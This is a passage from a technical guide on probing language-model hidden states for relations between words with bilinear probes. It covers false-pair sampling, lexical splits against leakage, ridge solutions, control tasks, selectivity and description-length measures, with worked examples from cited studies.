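where e_i^l is its vector at layer l, the weights w_l are positive and sum to 1, and γ is a learned scale. The fitted weights indicate which layers the probe relied on.

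With a bilinear score, however, a weighted mixture of layers makes the probe compare vectors from different layers. Expanding the product of two mixed vectors gives a term w_l w_m x_l^T M y_m for every combination of layers l and m, so one token at layer 3 is compared with the other at layer 20, for example. An attention head compares only vectors from the same layer. Training a separate probe for each layer is therefore safer for showing that a relation is available at a particular layer. This requires a validation set for choosing the best layer, because the highest of 32 noisy test scores will usually overstate what that layer contains.

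Cao and colleagues took their main results from the final layer. As a check, they divided each model's layers into four groups, from lower to upper, and probed the average of each group.

### Supplying false pairs

A translation vector or an affine map can be fitted to true pairs alone, but a bilinear probe also needs false pairs, since otherwise it could give every pair a high score. Random pairs are the easiest to make, but they are also the easiest to reject, because two random nouns usually concern different topics and a probe can detect that difference without detecting the relation.

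Ravichander and colleagues made true and false pairs harder to tell apart by taking the false category from the same broad class as the true one. For "robin", the false category could be "insect", since insects and birds are both animals. Swapping partners between true pairs is stricter, because no additive score can separate the swapped pairs from the true ones. For relations within a text, the other words in the sentence provide false pairs without extra data.

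Some pairs labeled false will be true, because no database lists every relation. The proportion of false pairs in the training data also affects the probabilities a probe outputs. Suppose a researcher keeps only one false pair in a hundred. If the probe fits the data well, this raises the constant b by about ln 100, or 4.6, and leaves the other parameters nearly unchanged. The probe still ranks pairs correctly, but its probabilities are far too high for the full set of pairs.

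### Splitting the data without leakage

Leakage is information shared between training and test pairs that lets a probe do well without the network encoding the relation. The most common source is shared words. If many training pairs end in "animal", a probe can do well on test pairs that end in "animal" by recognising that word alone. Researchers call this lexical memorisation. *HyperLex* (2016) found regression models that gave high scores even to the pair ("plant", "animal").

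The standard remedy is a lexical split, in which training and test pairs have no words in common. The split should be by lemma, the dictionary form, so that "body" and "bodies" count as the same word. It discards every pair that combines a training word with a test word. If a quarter of the lemmas go to the test set and pairs are spread evenly, the test set keeps 1/16 of the pairs, the training set keeps 9/16, and the remaining 6/16 are lost.

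The validation set also needs its own vocabulary. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) reports that when the validation set shares words with the training set, tuning selects settings that favour memorisation, which lowers performance on new words.

Even with a strict lexical split, a classifier can succeed without learning the relation. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) gives the example of "device" in the training set and "appliance" in the test set. Their vectors are close together and both are typical category names, so a classifier can learn that region of the vector space instead of memorizing the word. Swapped pairs expose this, as does a baseline given only one of the two words.

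Reversed pairs leak in a different way. If ("day", "night") is a training pair and ("night", "day") is a test pair, any symmetric matrix that fits the first also fits the second. A lexical split keeps both orders in the same set, but if the training set lists pairs in both orders, the probe can still learn from them the symmetry that a swap test is meant to detect.

The third kind of leakage comes from transitivity. A robin is a bird and a bird is an animal, so a robin is an animal. If the training set includes such implied pairs, the probe learns from them that distant categories count, and its success on other implied pairs is weak evidence about the network. A bilinear score is not transitive by default. For three orthogonal unit vectors x, y and z, the matrix M = x y^T + y z^T gives the pairs (x, y) and (y, z) a score of 1 but (x, z) a score of 0. Success on implied pairs is therefore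 informative if the probe was trained only on direct pairs.

### Four ways to fit the matrix

The loss determines which scores compete with each other. Hewitt and Liang's probe for grammatical heads makes the candidate partners compete. For a word x in a sentence of T words, the probability that y_j is its head is

P(y_j | x) = exp(x^T M y_j) / Σ_k exp(x^T M y_k),

and the loss is minus the logarithm of the right word's probability. This works when x has exactly one partner. Hewitt and Liang leave out the root of the sentence, which has no head among the other words. For a relation that some tokens do not take part in, the builder can add a dummy candidate that means "none".

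Cao and colleagues made the relations compete instead. Each relation r has its own matrix, and

P(r | x, y) = exp(x^T M_r y) / Σ_q exp(x^T M_q y).

Adding the same matrix C to every M_r changes every score for a pair by the same amount, x^T C y, so the probabilities don't change. The data therefore determine only the differences between matrices. Inspecting the synonymy matrix by itself, for instance to see whether it is symmetric, would be a mistake because C could be any matrix.

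The yes/no loss treats each pair separately, so a token can have no partners or several. For a pair with score s, the loss is −log σ(s) if the pair is true and −log(1 − σ(s)) if it is false, where σ is the sigmoid. Ravichander and colleagues used this kind of loss, though their probe was a small network with a hidden layer of 300 units. It took as input the two vectors, their difference and their coordinate-by-coordinate product.

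Ridge regression fits M to a table of all pairs, with 1 for each true pair and 0 for the rest. It minimises squared error plus a penalty on large entries of M, and it has an exact solution.

| Set-up | What competes | What it requires | What the loss ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over partners | Candidates for one token | One right partner per token | Anything that depends only on x |
| Softmax over relations | Relations for one pair | One relation per pair, with "unrelated" as a class | Anything that all the relations' scores share |
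| Yes/no loss | Nothing | A sample of false pairs | Nothing |
| Ridge regression | Nothing | A complete table and one vector per entity | Nothing |

A probe fitted with a softmax over candidate partners may fail when its scores are used for yes/no decisions. Suppose a word's true partner scores 2 and two false candidates score 1 each. The softmax ranks the true partner first, with a probability of 0.58. But σ(1) is 0.73, so a yes/no threshold of 0.5 accepts all three. Adding 10 to every score would not change the softmax, but it would greatly increase the binary cross-entropy and squared-error losses. With a target of 1, squared error also penalises a true pair as heavily for scoring 3 as for scoring −1.

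The first three set-ups need gradient descent, and a matrix with millions of entries needs regularisation. Hewitt and Liang halved the learning rate after each epoch that did not set a new lowest loss on the development set, and stopped after four such epochs in a row. Their bilinear probe improved from 89.0% to 90.4% with dropout of 0.4, and to 91.0% with a weight decay of 0.01, which penalises squared weights as ridge regression does. They measured these gains on the development set, so the figures may be slightly optimistic. Control tasks, which have random labels, are another way to choose such settings.

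### Deriving the ridge solution

Put the vectors of n entities in the rows of a matrix A, so that A M A^T contains the scores of all n² ordered pairs. Let X be the table of ones and zeros. With ‖·‖² as the sum of squared entries, ridge regression minimises

L(M) = ½‖X − A M A^T‖² + (λ/2)‖M‖².

The derivative is zero when

A^T A M A^T A + λM = A^T X A.

This is a linear system with one unknown for each entry of M. The study of invented families uses vectors of 896 numbers, so the system has 802,816 unknowns and its coefficient matrix has about 6.4 × 10¹¹ entries.

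The singular value decomposition makes the problem manageable. It writes A as U S V^T, where U and V have orthonormal columns and S is diagonal with entries s_1, s_2 and so on. Each column of V is a direction in the network's vector space, and s_i measures how strongly the entities' vectors extend along the i-th of them. Since A^T A = V S² V^T, multiplying the equation by V^T on the left and V on the right gives

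S² (V^T M V) S² + λ(V^T M V) = S (U^T X U) S.

S is diagonal, so no entry of V^T M V depends on any other, and

(V^T M V)_ij = s_i s_j (U^T X U)_ij / (s_i² s_j² + λ).

Multiplying by V on the left and V^T on the right recovers M. If there are fewer entities than dimensions, M is zero along directions in which no entity's representation has a component.

A case with two entities can be solved by hand. Let the subject's vector be (1, 0) and the object's (0, 1), so that A, U, S and V are all identity matrices. The relation holds only from subject to object, so X has a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. With λ = 0.1, the top right entry of M is 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.909, and the other entries are zero. Now suppose a subject that was not in the training data has the vector (0.9, 0.1).

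| Pair | Score |
|---|---|
| Training subject, object | 0.909 |
| Held-out subject, object | 0.9 × 0.909 = 0.818 |
| Object, held-out subject | 0 |
| Held-out subject with itself | 0.9 × 0.909 × 0.1 = 0.082 |

The probe generalises to the new subject because the new subject's vector is close to the old one, and it also distinguishes the direction of the relation. With λ = 1, the entry would be 0.5 and the held-out pair would score 0.45. The pair would still rank first, but a fixed threshold of 0.5 would reject it. Ridge scores therefore need a ranking metric or a threshold chosen on validation data.

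The penalty shrinks scores most in directions where the vectors vary little. If the object's vector is (0, 0.1) instead, the entry of M is 0.1/(0.01 + 0.1), which is again 0.909, but the true pair now scores only 0.091. In general, the fit keeps a fraction s_i² s_j²/(s_i² s_j² + λ) of the pattern in the table for directions i and j. This shrinkage may help protect against noise, but it can also hide a relation that the network stores in a low-variance direction.

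The effect of λ depends on the scale of the vectors. Doubling the length of every vector multiplies s_i² s_j² by 16, so the same λ regularizes the fit much less. If vector lengths differ between layers, either the vectors need rescaling or each layer needs its own search for λ. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* searched λ values from 0.001 to 0.1 for each layer and relation.

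If subjects and objects have separate matrices of vectors, A = U S V^T and B = P T Q^T, the same steps give

(V^T M Q)_ij = s_i t_j (U^T X P)_ij / (s_i² t_j² + λ),

where t_j are the diagonal entries of T. The exact solution does depend on a complete table. If the builder wants to leave out doubtful pairs, or to compare tokens only within the same sentence, the equations no longer separate and gradient descent is the practical choice.

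### Choosing a metric

Accuracy is a fair measure when half the pairs are true, because a probe that always answers "no" then scores 50%. It is useless for a full table of pairs. With 1,250 people from 125 families with three marriages each, only 375 of the 1,562,500 entries for "husband" are true, so the same probe scores 99.98%.

The F1 score avoids this problem. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of accepted pairs that are true, and recall, the share of true pairs that the probe accepts. But it changes with the proportion of false pairs, so F1 scores from data sets with different proportions are not comparable. Suppose a probe accepts 90% of true pairs and 10% of false ones. With 100 of each, its F1 is 0.90. With 100 true pairs and 900 false ones, it accepts 90 of each, and its F1 drops to 0.64.

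When the probe has to choose a partner, the natural metric is how often it ranks the right one first. The baseline should be the best accuracy possible without comparing the tokens. For the invented families this was one in three, because a probe that recognised the family and the relation but ignored the subject could still narrow the choice to three candidates.

### A full example: six relations between nouns

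The July 2026 study by Cao and colleagues applies most of these precautions. It takes its words from SemCor, a collection of articles in which annotators marked the sense of each word, and its relations from WordNet. The six relations are hypernymy (from "robin" to "bird") and its reverse, hyponymy; holonymy (from "leg" to "body") and its reverse, meronymy; synonymy; and antonymy. A seventh class contains 500,000 random unrelated pairs.

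The examples are 2.7 million triplets, each consisting of two noun tokens and their relation. Before training, Cao and colleagues removed implied hypernyms, one copy of any pair that appeared in both orders, and synonyms with the same lemma. They also removed pairs from the same sentence, in case the probe used co-occurrence as a shortcut. The network therefore never processed the two tokens of a pair together, so no attention head could have compared them. This means the study concerns what each vector holds about a word's meaning. The same-sentence filter cannot be used when probing for coreference or binding, because those relations exist only within a text.

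The experimenters divided the lemmas into four groups and tested on each in turn, after training on the other three for five epochs. They repeated the whole procedure ten times. They also trained an identical probe on random vectors and subtracted its score. The results for LLaMA-3.1-8B show how much this subtraction matters. The last two columns are scores after subtraction.

| Relation | Lemma pairs | Token triplets | Raw F1 | Controlled F1 | Controlled direction score |
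|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 6,123 | 769,979 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Hyponymy | 6,127 | 753,224 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Holonymy | 546 | 186,536 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Meronymy | 537 | 205,049 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Synonymy | 2,496 | 194,674 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Antonymy | 125 | 95,066 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Unrelated | 493,500 | 500,000 | 0.62 | 0.46 | – |

Hypernymy has the highest raw score of the six relations, but holonymy overtakes it after subtracting the score of a probe on random vectors. That control probe scores about 0.24 for hypernymy and 0.05 for holonymy because hypernym pairs are more common. It can learn these frequencies even though its scoring function has no constant term. The random numbers lie between 0 and 1, so all the vectors share a positive average, and the product of those averages acts as a constant. Random vectors centred on zero would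 have given a weaker control. After subtraction, the highest possible score is 0.76 for hypernymy and 0.95 for holonymy.

Cao and colleagues conclude that words in asymmetric relations such as hypernymy occupy fairly distinct regions of the space, while synonyms and antonyms do not. The contrast is clear for synonymy, but the evidence on antonymy is thin because the 95,066 antonymy triplets repeat only 125 lemma pairs. If those pairs were spread evenly across four groups of lemmas, about 70 would be available for training each time and about eight for testing. These are very few pairs for learning a matrix with 16.8 million entries. With so few, little can be concluded from the antonymy scores of 0.16 for fastText, an older method with one fixed vector per word, and 0.15 for LLaMA.

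The high score for unrelated words may be due more to the sampling than to the space, because random nouns are easy to recognise as unrelated. Harder false pairs might have lowered the score. The study also did not include a probe given only one word of each pair. Such a probe could partly distinguish hypernymy from hyponymy by detecting which words are general, although this would not help it reject a general word paired with an unrelated one.

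The direction scores come from the swap test, on which no model scored above 0.18 for any relation. Of the other two language models, ModernBERT, which is trained to fill in masked words, reached at most 0.13, and LLaDA, a diffusion model that also uses context on both sides, reached at most 0.06.

The transitivity test set had 6.9 million implied triplets, with words two to nine steps apart in WordNet. LLaMA's controlled F1 stayed above 0.10 up to six steps, then declined and was below zero at nine. It averaged 0.15 for hypernymy and 0.12 for hyponymy across distances, while LLaDA's averages were negative. Cao and colleagues suggest that distant words appear in less similar contexts. For example, a "gym" and a "building" are both places that contain things, but little in the context of "object" connects it to a gym.

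#### Word or context

The same study tested whether the scores depended more on the word itself or on its context. To remove the word, the experimenters replaced it with a mask token in the two bidirectional models. LLaMA has no mask token, so they used the vector at the preceding token. To remove the context, they altered attention so that each token attended either equally to all tokens or only to itself. They then retrained the probes and measured the change in controlled F1.

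| Relation | LLaMA, word removed | LLaMA, context removed | ModernBERT, word removed | ModernBERT, context removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Hyponymy | −0.17 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.14 |
| Holonymy | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| Synonymy | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.06 |

LLaMA relied more on the word for all six relations, whereas ModernBERT and LLaDA relied more on context. One passage in the paper's discussion states the opposite, but the abstract and conclusion agree with the figures. For implied hypernyms, the word mattered more in all three models.

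The comparison between models is slightly uneven because removing the word also leaves LLaMA with less context than the others. A masked token can still use the words after it, while the token before a noun in LLaMA can use only the words before it. This difference may account for part of LLaMA's larger loss.

### The same relation at 93% or 58%

Cao and colleagues used only the strict split, so we can't tell from their results how much a looser one would have added. Ravichander and colleagues had measured this for hypernymy in BERT. They took words from nine categories, such as birds, insects and tools, and placed each word in sentences from Wikipedia. Half of the pairs were true. The specific words were new in both test conditions, but in one of them the category names had appeared in training.

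| Input to the probe | Category names seen in training | Both words new |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, both words | 92.8% | 58.5% |
| BERT, category name only | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| Best fixed word vectors, both words | 62.5% | 58.2% |

In the first condition, the probe reached 92.8% on new specific words paired with familiar categories. Cao and colleagues reverse this condition in their summary of the experiment, describing the category name as new and the specific word as familiar.

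Lexical memorisation in its usual form cannot explain that score, because the category name alone did not help predict the correct answer, so the probe had to use both words. But with so few categories, it could succeed by learning a separate test for each one, such as whether a vector looks like a bird's when the other word is "bird". Success of this kind would show that BERT's vectors group birds together, which single-token readouts could also establish, but it would not require a general pattern linking words to their categories.

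When the categories were new, BERT's advantage over fixed word vectors almost disappeared. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that their classifier could find no systematic hypernymy function in BERT. But the test was demanding, because the probe had to learn what a category is from fewer than nine categories, and each test fold contained between 112 and 232 pairs. Cao and colleagues used thousands of lemma pairs, and when both words were new, ModernBERT scored 0.23 above random vectors for hypernymy. Their random unrelated pairs were easier to reject than Ravichander and colleagues' false categories, so the two results are compatible with a weak general pattern that a probe needs many categories to find.

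## Checking how much the probe learned by itself

A probe is trained on labelled pairs, so it can succeed by learning the labels instead of reading the relation from the network. How much it can learn this way depends on its capacity to memorise, which can be calculated for a full relation matrix.

### A matrix that fits any table

Put the vectors of n entities in the rows of a matrix A, and let X be any n-by-n table of ones and zeros. If the vectors are linearly independent, which requires n ≤ d, then A A^T has an inverse, and the pseudoinverse of A is

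A⁺ = A^T (A A^T)⁻¹, so that A A⁺ = I.

Now choose M = A⁺ X (A⁺)^T. The table of scores is

A M A^T = (A A⁺) X (A A⁺)^T = X.

The matrix reproduces every entry of X exactly, whether X lists real marriages or the results of coin tosses, so perfect training accuracy with fewer entities than dimensions is no evidence about the network. The matrix is also the limit of the ridge solution as λ goes to zero. If subjects and objects have separate vectors in A and B, the same argument works with M = A⁺ X (B⁺)^T.

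Held-out entities do provide a test. The scores of a new entity z against the training entities are z^T M A^T = (z^T A⁺) X, a weighted sum of the rows of X. The probe therefore scores z by combining the known relations of the training entities whose vectors combine to approximate z, which helps predict z's partners only if entities with similar vectors have related partners. An entity orthogonal to all the training entities scores zero with every entity.

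Having more entities than dimensions does not make training accuracy safe either, because most metrics ask only for the right ranking. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculated how many random pairs a matrix can store if each subject must score higher with its own object than with any other. For random Gaussian vectors in high dimensions, the limit p satisfies

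p ln p = d²/2.

At d = 4,096, p is about 630,000. At d = 896, the width in the study of invented families, p is about 38,000, while that study had only 1,250 people. These values are asymptotic, and the matrices in Giorlandino and colleagues' experiments stored somewhat more than the formula predicts. Hidden states are also not random Gaussian vectors, so the figures are only a guide.

This capacity can still be large when the rank is limited. Giorlandino and colleagues' formula for low-rank matrices gives about 46,000 pairs at rank 64 and d = 4,096, more than most data sets contain for a single relation. At low rank, p ln p is close to the number of parameters, where p is the number of pairs.

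*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted a tensor network, a model that multiplies vectors for the relation, the subject and the object together, to arithmetic facts. With random vectors in place of the relation vectors, the network still memorised the training pairs perfectly, but its performance on held-out pairs collapsed.

### The control task for dependency edges

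Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring memorisation directly, by training the same probe on a task that the network cannot have learned. Their real task was to find each word's grammatical head. For the control task, they assigned one of three behaviours at random to each word type, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary:

- attach to itself
- attach to the first word of the sentence
- attach to the last word of the sentence

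The control task randomly assigns each word a rule for which word it attaches to. If "dog" is assigned "first", every "dog" in the corpus attaches to the first word of its sentence. The network can't have learned this rule in training, because it was chosen at random. A probe that recognises "dog" can still learn the rule and apply it to new sentences, because it is the same in every sentence. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

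Hewitt and Liang's 2019 results are for the first contextual layer of ELMo. The "tuned" rows use settings they picked by hand for high accuracy and selectivity.

| Probe | Setting | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | Default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear | Dropout 0.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Bilinear | Tuned | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| One hidden layer | Default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
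| One hidden layer | Dropout 0.4 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| One hidden layer | Tuned | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Two hidden layers | Default | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Two hidden layers | Dropout 0.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| Two hidden layers | Tuned | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

The paper's text does not match this table. Hewitt and Liang write that the bilinear probe has a selectivity of 16.7 "with no regularization", compared with −0.7 and 1.3 for the two networks. In the table, 16.7 and 1.3 are the results with dropout, and the corresponding default figures are 6.6 and 1.9.

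The difference matters because many researchers choose linear and bilinear probes for their selectivity. Stanford NLP's blog post on the same experiments, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, describes both kinds as "considerably more selective" than networks with hidden layers. The results support this well for linear probes. The default linear probe for parts of speech had a selectivity of 26.0, against 4.5 for a network with one hidden layer. But the default bilinear probe is only a few points more selective than the networks. The tuned network with one hidden layer nearly matches it, at 6.2, and is more accurate on the real task. A bilinear form therefore does not guarantee selectivity, and anyone who relies on selectivity should measure it for their own probe and settings.

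A bilinear score can learn most of this control task with very few directions. If one linear readout of x identifies the words that were assigned "first", and one readout of y identifies the first word of a sentence, their product is a rank-1 bilinear term. A second such term does the same for "last". So the task mainly tests whether the probe can recognise word types, and a probe could do well on it with far less capacity than memorising a random table of pairs would need.

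#### Reading a low or negative selectivity

The control accuracy of 82.4% measures how well the probe can memorise, not whether it relied on memorisation in the real task. The head of "dog" changes from sentence to sentence, so a probe that had memorised a fixed answer for each word type would score far below 82.4% on the real task. A selectivity of 6.6 therefore does not mean that the network supplied only 6.6 of the 89.0 points.

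For the same reason, a negative value does not prove that the information is missing. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracked selectivity during the training of two Pythia language models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Selectivity for the length and depth of dependencies was negative at every checkpoint, because word identity was easier to read than these properties of the sentence, but it rose steadily during training.

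High selectivity can also mislead, because a probe that merely favours every noun–verb pair would fail the control task but do fairly well on the real one. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but swapped pairs are still needed to rule out such a probe.

### Building a control for another relation

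For a relation with a fixed list of pairs, such as "is the capital of", the simplest control shuffles the objects among the subjects. Each subject keeps its new object in every sentence. Shuffling doesn't change which words appear in each role or how often, so a probe that uses only single-token properties will do equally well on the original and shuffled data.

Suppose each capital has the same two-number vector as its country: Paris and France (1, 0), Rome and Italy (0, 1), Madrid and Spain (0.6, 0.8), Berlin and Germany (−0.8, 0.6). The training set contains only Paris and Rome. For the true pairs, the pseudoinverse formula gives the identity matrix. For the control, which matches Paris with Italy and Rome with France, it gives a matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, and both matrices fit their training labels perfectly.

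| Held-out pair | Score after training on true pairs | Score after training on shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Madrid, Spain | 1 | 0.96 |
| Madrid, Germany | 0 | −0.28 |
| Berlin, Germany | 1 | −0.96 |
| Berlin, Spain | 0 | −0.28 |

The first probe matches both held-out capitals to the right countries. The second chooses Spain for both. Its test labels are shuffled, like its training labels, and pair Madrid with Germany and Berlin with Spain. It therefore gets one of the two right, which is chance. Selectivity is the first probe's accuracy minus the second's, or 100% − 50% = 50 points.

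If the test had used new sentences about Paris and Rome instead, both probes would have scored about 100% and selectivity would have been zero. Testing on familiar entities in new sentences measures how much the probe can memorise, whereas new entities are used to check whether it has found a pattern that extends beyond the training pairs.

This explains why papers disagree about whether control tasks are still worth running. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, left them out for the sound reason that no word appeared in both training and test, so memorised words could not help. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* ran controls on such a split for its tasks about short word sequences. The controls had a negative R², which is worse than always predicting the average, so subtracting their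 scores made selectivity higher than the probe's own score. On a strict lexical split, it is better to check that the control scores at chance than to subtract its score. If the control is clearly above chance, something other than the relation is helping the probe, such as a very common object.

Shuffling does not suit relations that change with the text, such as who lives where, because there is no fixed list of objects to shuffle. Hewitt and Liang's design is easier to adapt. The experimenter randomly assigns each name to either the first or the last country in a passage, and keeps that choice of first or last across all passages.

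#### Controls for things other than words

A probe can also exploit a cue other than word identity, in which case the control has to target that cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from the model's written reasoning would succeed. Transplants of states from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position.

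The second control is the stricter test of whether the probe uses more than position. All 50 probes had a larger area under the ROC curve (the chance that a probe scores a random successful state above a random failed one) than this control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen. For a pairwise probe, the equivalent would be to shuffle true and false labels among pairs that are the same number of words apart or, in images, among pairs of patches that are the same distance apart.

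What a control can detect depends on how the labels are shuffled. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swapped labels between whole sequences, using ten permutations and three model seeds. In its parity task, control accuracy stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes reached at least 0.9997. Swapping whole sequences keeps any link between label and position, so the low control accuracy rules out a positional shortcut. The control does not measure memorisation, because the test sequences also get labels from unrelated sequences, and even a probe with unlimited capacity would score no better than a guess from position. Measuring how much a probe can memorise requires a rule that also holds in the test set, such as one fixed behaviour per word.

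Repeating the random draw is good practice for any of these controls. A few very common words make up much of a corpus, so the random assignment of one word, such as "the" or "of", can noticeably change the control's difficulty.

### Random vectors and untrained networks

The other baseline keeps the labels and replaces the representations. Giving each word type a fixed random vector preserves word identity and removes everything else. An untrained network also mixes in information from neighbouring words, so probing it shows what the architecture provides before any learning.

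Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained version of its contextual layers. The control column below is accuracy on the real task minus selectivity. The first-layer figures differ slightly from those in the earlier table.

| Representation | Real accuracy, bilinear probe | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 79.9 | 84.2 | −4.3 |
| ELMo, first layer | 89.7 | 83.0 | 6.7 |
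| ELMo, second layer | 84.5 | 78.3 | 6.2 |

Training raised accuracy in the first layer by 9.8 points, although it made word types slightly harder to memorise. This comparison is stronger evidence about ELMo than the selectivity of 6.7 alone, because better memorisation cannot explain the gain. The untrained network's accuracy of 79.9% also shows how high a baseline can be, though that network still included some learning because its input vectors came from the trained model.

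A lookup table of words can be a strong baseline when a task gives the probe the correct pair of words and asks only for the type of dependency between them. In *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020), looking up labels from the training set gave 68% accuracy in English. Probes for facts need a similar check, because many subjects share an object. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) used different subjects for training and testing, and compared its linear probes with a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

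### Rank limits, dropout and weight decay

Reducing a probe's capacity should lower control accuracy while leaving real accuracy mostly intact. Hewitt and Liang tried several methods on dependency edges, including rank limits from 5 to 100 and weight decay from 0.01 to 10. For the bilinear probe, dropout of 0.4 was the most effective setting they reported, cutting control accuracy by 8.7 points without reducing real accuracy. Their best-known conclusion, that dropout does not reliably make probes more selective, applies to networks with hidden layers.

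Weight decay of 0.01, the setting chosen for the bilinear probe, gave higher accuracy on the real task but less than half the selectivity. So "tuned for selectivity" here means a compromise between selectivity and accuracy. Using fewer training sentences helped with parts of speech, where the real task needed fewer examples than the control task, but it lowered accuracy on dependency edges too much to be useful.

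Limiting a probe's capacity also favours whatever information is easiest to extract, which is often the word's identity. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues penalised the sum of a linear probe's singular values, a softer version of a rank limit. Among the simplest probes, those given one learned vector per word type predicted parts of speech and dependency labels better than those given BERT representations. Choosing the simplest probe would therefore lead to the absurd conclusion that these word vectors encode more grammar than BERT.

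### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. A probe that predicts the labels well shortens the message, but the receiver also needs the probe, so a complicated one adds bits.

The online code includes this cost without sending any parameters. Sender and receiver agree on a training procedure and divide n labelled examples into blocks ending at t_1, t_2 and so on, up to t_S = n. The first block uses a uniform code over K labels. Both sides then train a probe on everything sent so far and use it to encode the next block:

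L = t_1 log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(block i + 1),

where p_i is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks, and the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1.

For example, consider 1,000 yes/no pairs with blocks ending at 100, 300 and 1,000. The first 100 labels take 100 bits. Suppose a probe trained on them encodes each of the next 200 in 0.6 bits, and one trained on the first 300 encodes each of the last 700 in 0.2 bits. The total is 100 + 120 + 140 = 360 bits. On a control task, the probe might use 1 bit per label in the second block and 0.8 in the third, for a total of 100 + 200 + 560 = 860 bits, even if it reached the same accuracy after training on all 1,000 pairs. The code is longer because memorising takes more examples than learning a regular pattern.

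The method works for any probe that outputs probabilities. For a bilinear probe that chooses a head among T words, the uniform code uses log₂ T bits per word. When true pairs are rare, a code based on the label frequencies is a fairer baseline, because even a useless probe looks good compared with a uniform code.

The variational code includes the probe's parameters explicitly. It treats each weight as uncertain, with a prior distribution α and a fitted distribution β, and minimises

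L = KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p(y_i | x_i)].

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the code length needed to describe how the fitted weights differ from the prior. The second is the average code length of the labels given those weights.

On ELMo's non-contextual layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored higher on the control task for parts of speech (96.3%) than on the real task (93.7%). The online code was still longer for the control task (302 kilobits) than for the real task (173 kilobits). Voita and Titov repeated the comparison on that layer with ten probe settings. Accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of them, but the description length was shorter for the real task in all ten.

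Their control experiments covered only parts of speech, but they also compared trained and untrained ELMo on tasks with two inputs. The probe was a network applied to the concatenated vectors. Code lengths are in kilobits.

| Task and layer | Accuracy, trained / untrained | Online code, trained / untrained | Variational code, trained / untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels, first layer | 94.0 / 90.3 | 74 / 106 | 80 / 103 |
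| Coreference, first layer | 92.9 / 90.7 | 51 / 65 | 50.3 / 54.5 |
| Coreference, second layer | 92.2 / 90.4 | 55 / 65 | 56.8 / 54.3 |

For dependency labels, both codes show a clear advantage for the trained network. Voita and Titov report that the two codes agree, but they differ in the last row, where the variational code is slightly shorter for the untrained network. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues point out that such a code depends on the chosen prior, which a researcher could adjust to favour a particular probe. The online code avoids this problem and needs no change to the probe, so it is easier to use with a bilinear score. Researchers still use description-length probes on language models, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

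### Is a better probe a better measurement?

All these methods assume that a probe can be too powerful. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the assumption. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label T and a representation R, which is how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about T. For any probe q,

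I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average loss on new data. A probe with a lower loss gives a tighter bound. On this view, one should always use the most accurate probe available, and there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that finds the information.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues also object to control tasks themselves, because they see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising words, which is part of knowing a language. The ideal solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising.

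The argument is valid, but Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues show that it also implies that probing may reveal nothing about BERT. If BERT gives every sentence a distinct set of vectors, one could in principle recover the sentence from them. The vectors then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would reveal facts only about English. The same would hold for an untrained network that gives every sentence distinct vectors. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues therefore call for a rigorous definition of how easily information can be extracted, which Hewitt and Liang, and Voita and Titov, were trying to measure.

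Ease of extraction also affects their results. They compared BERT with fastText and called the extra information from BERT the gain. For English dependency labels, the remaining uncertainty was 0.45 bits with BERT and 1.00 with fastText, a gain of 0.55 bits out of 4.48. In theory the gain can never be negative, but the estimate for Turkish parts of speech was −0.13 bits because the probes had to learn from limited data. Even a search for the best possible probe therefore measures what a particular probe can learn from a particular data set.

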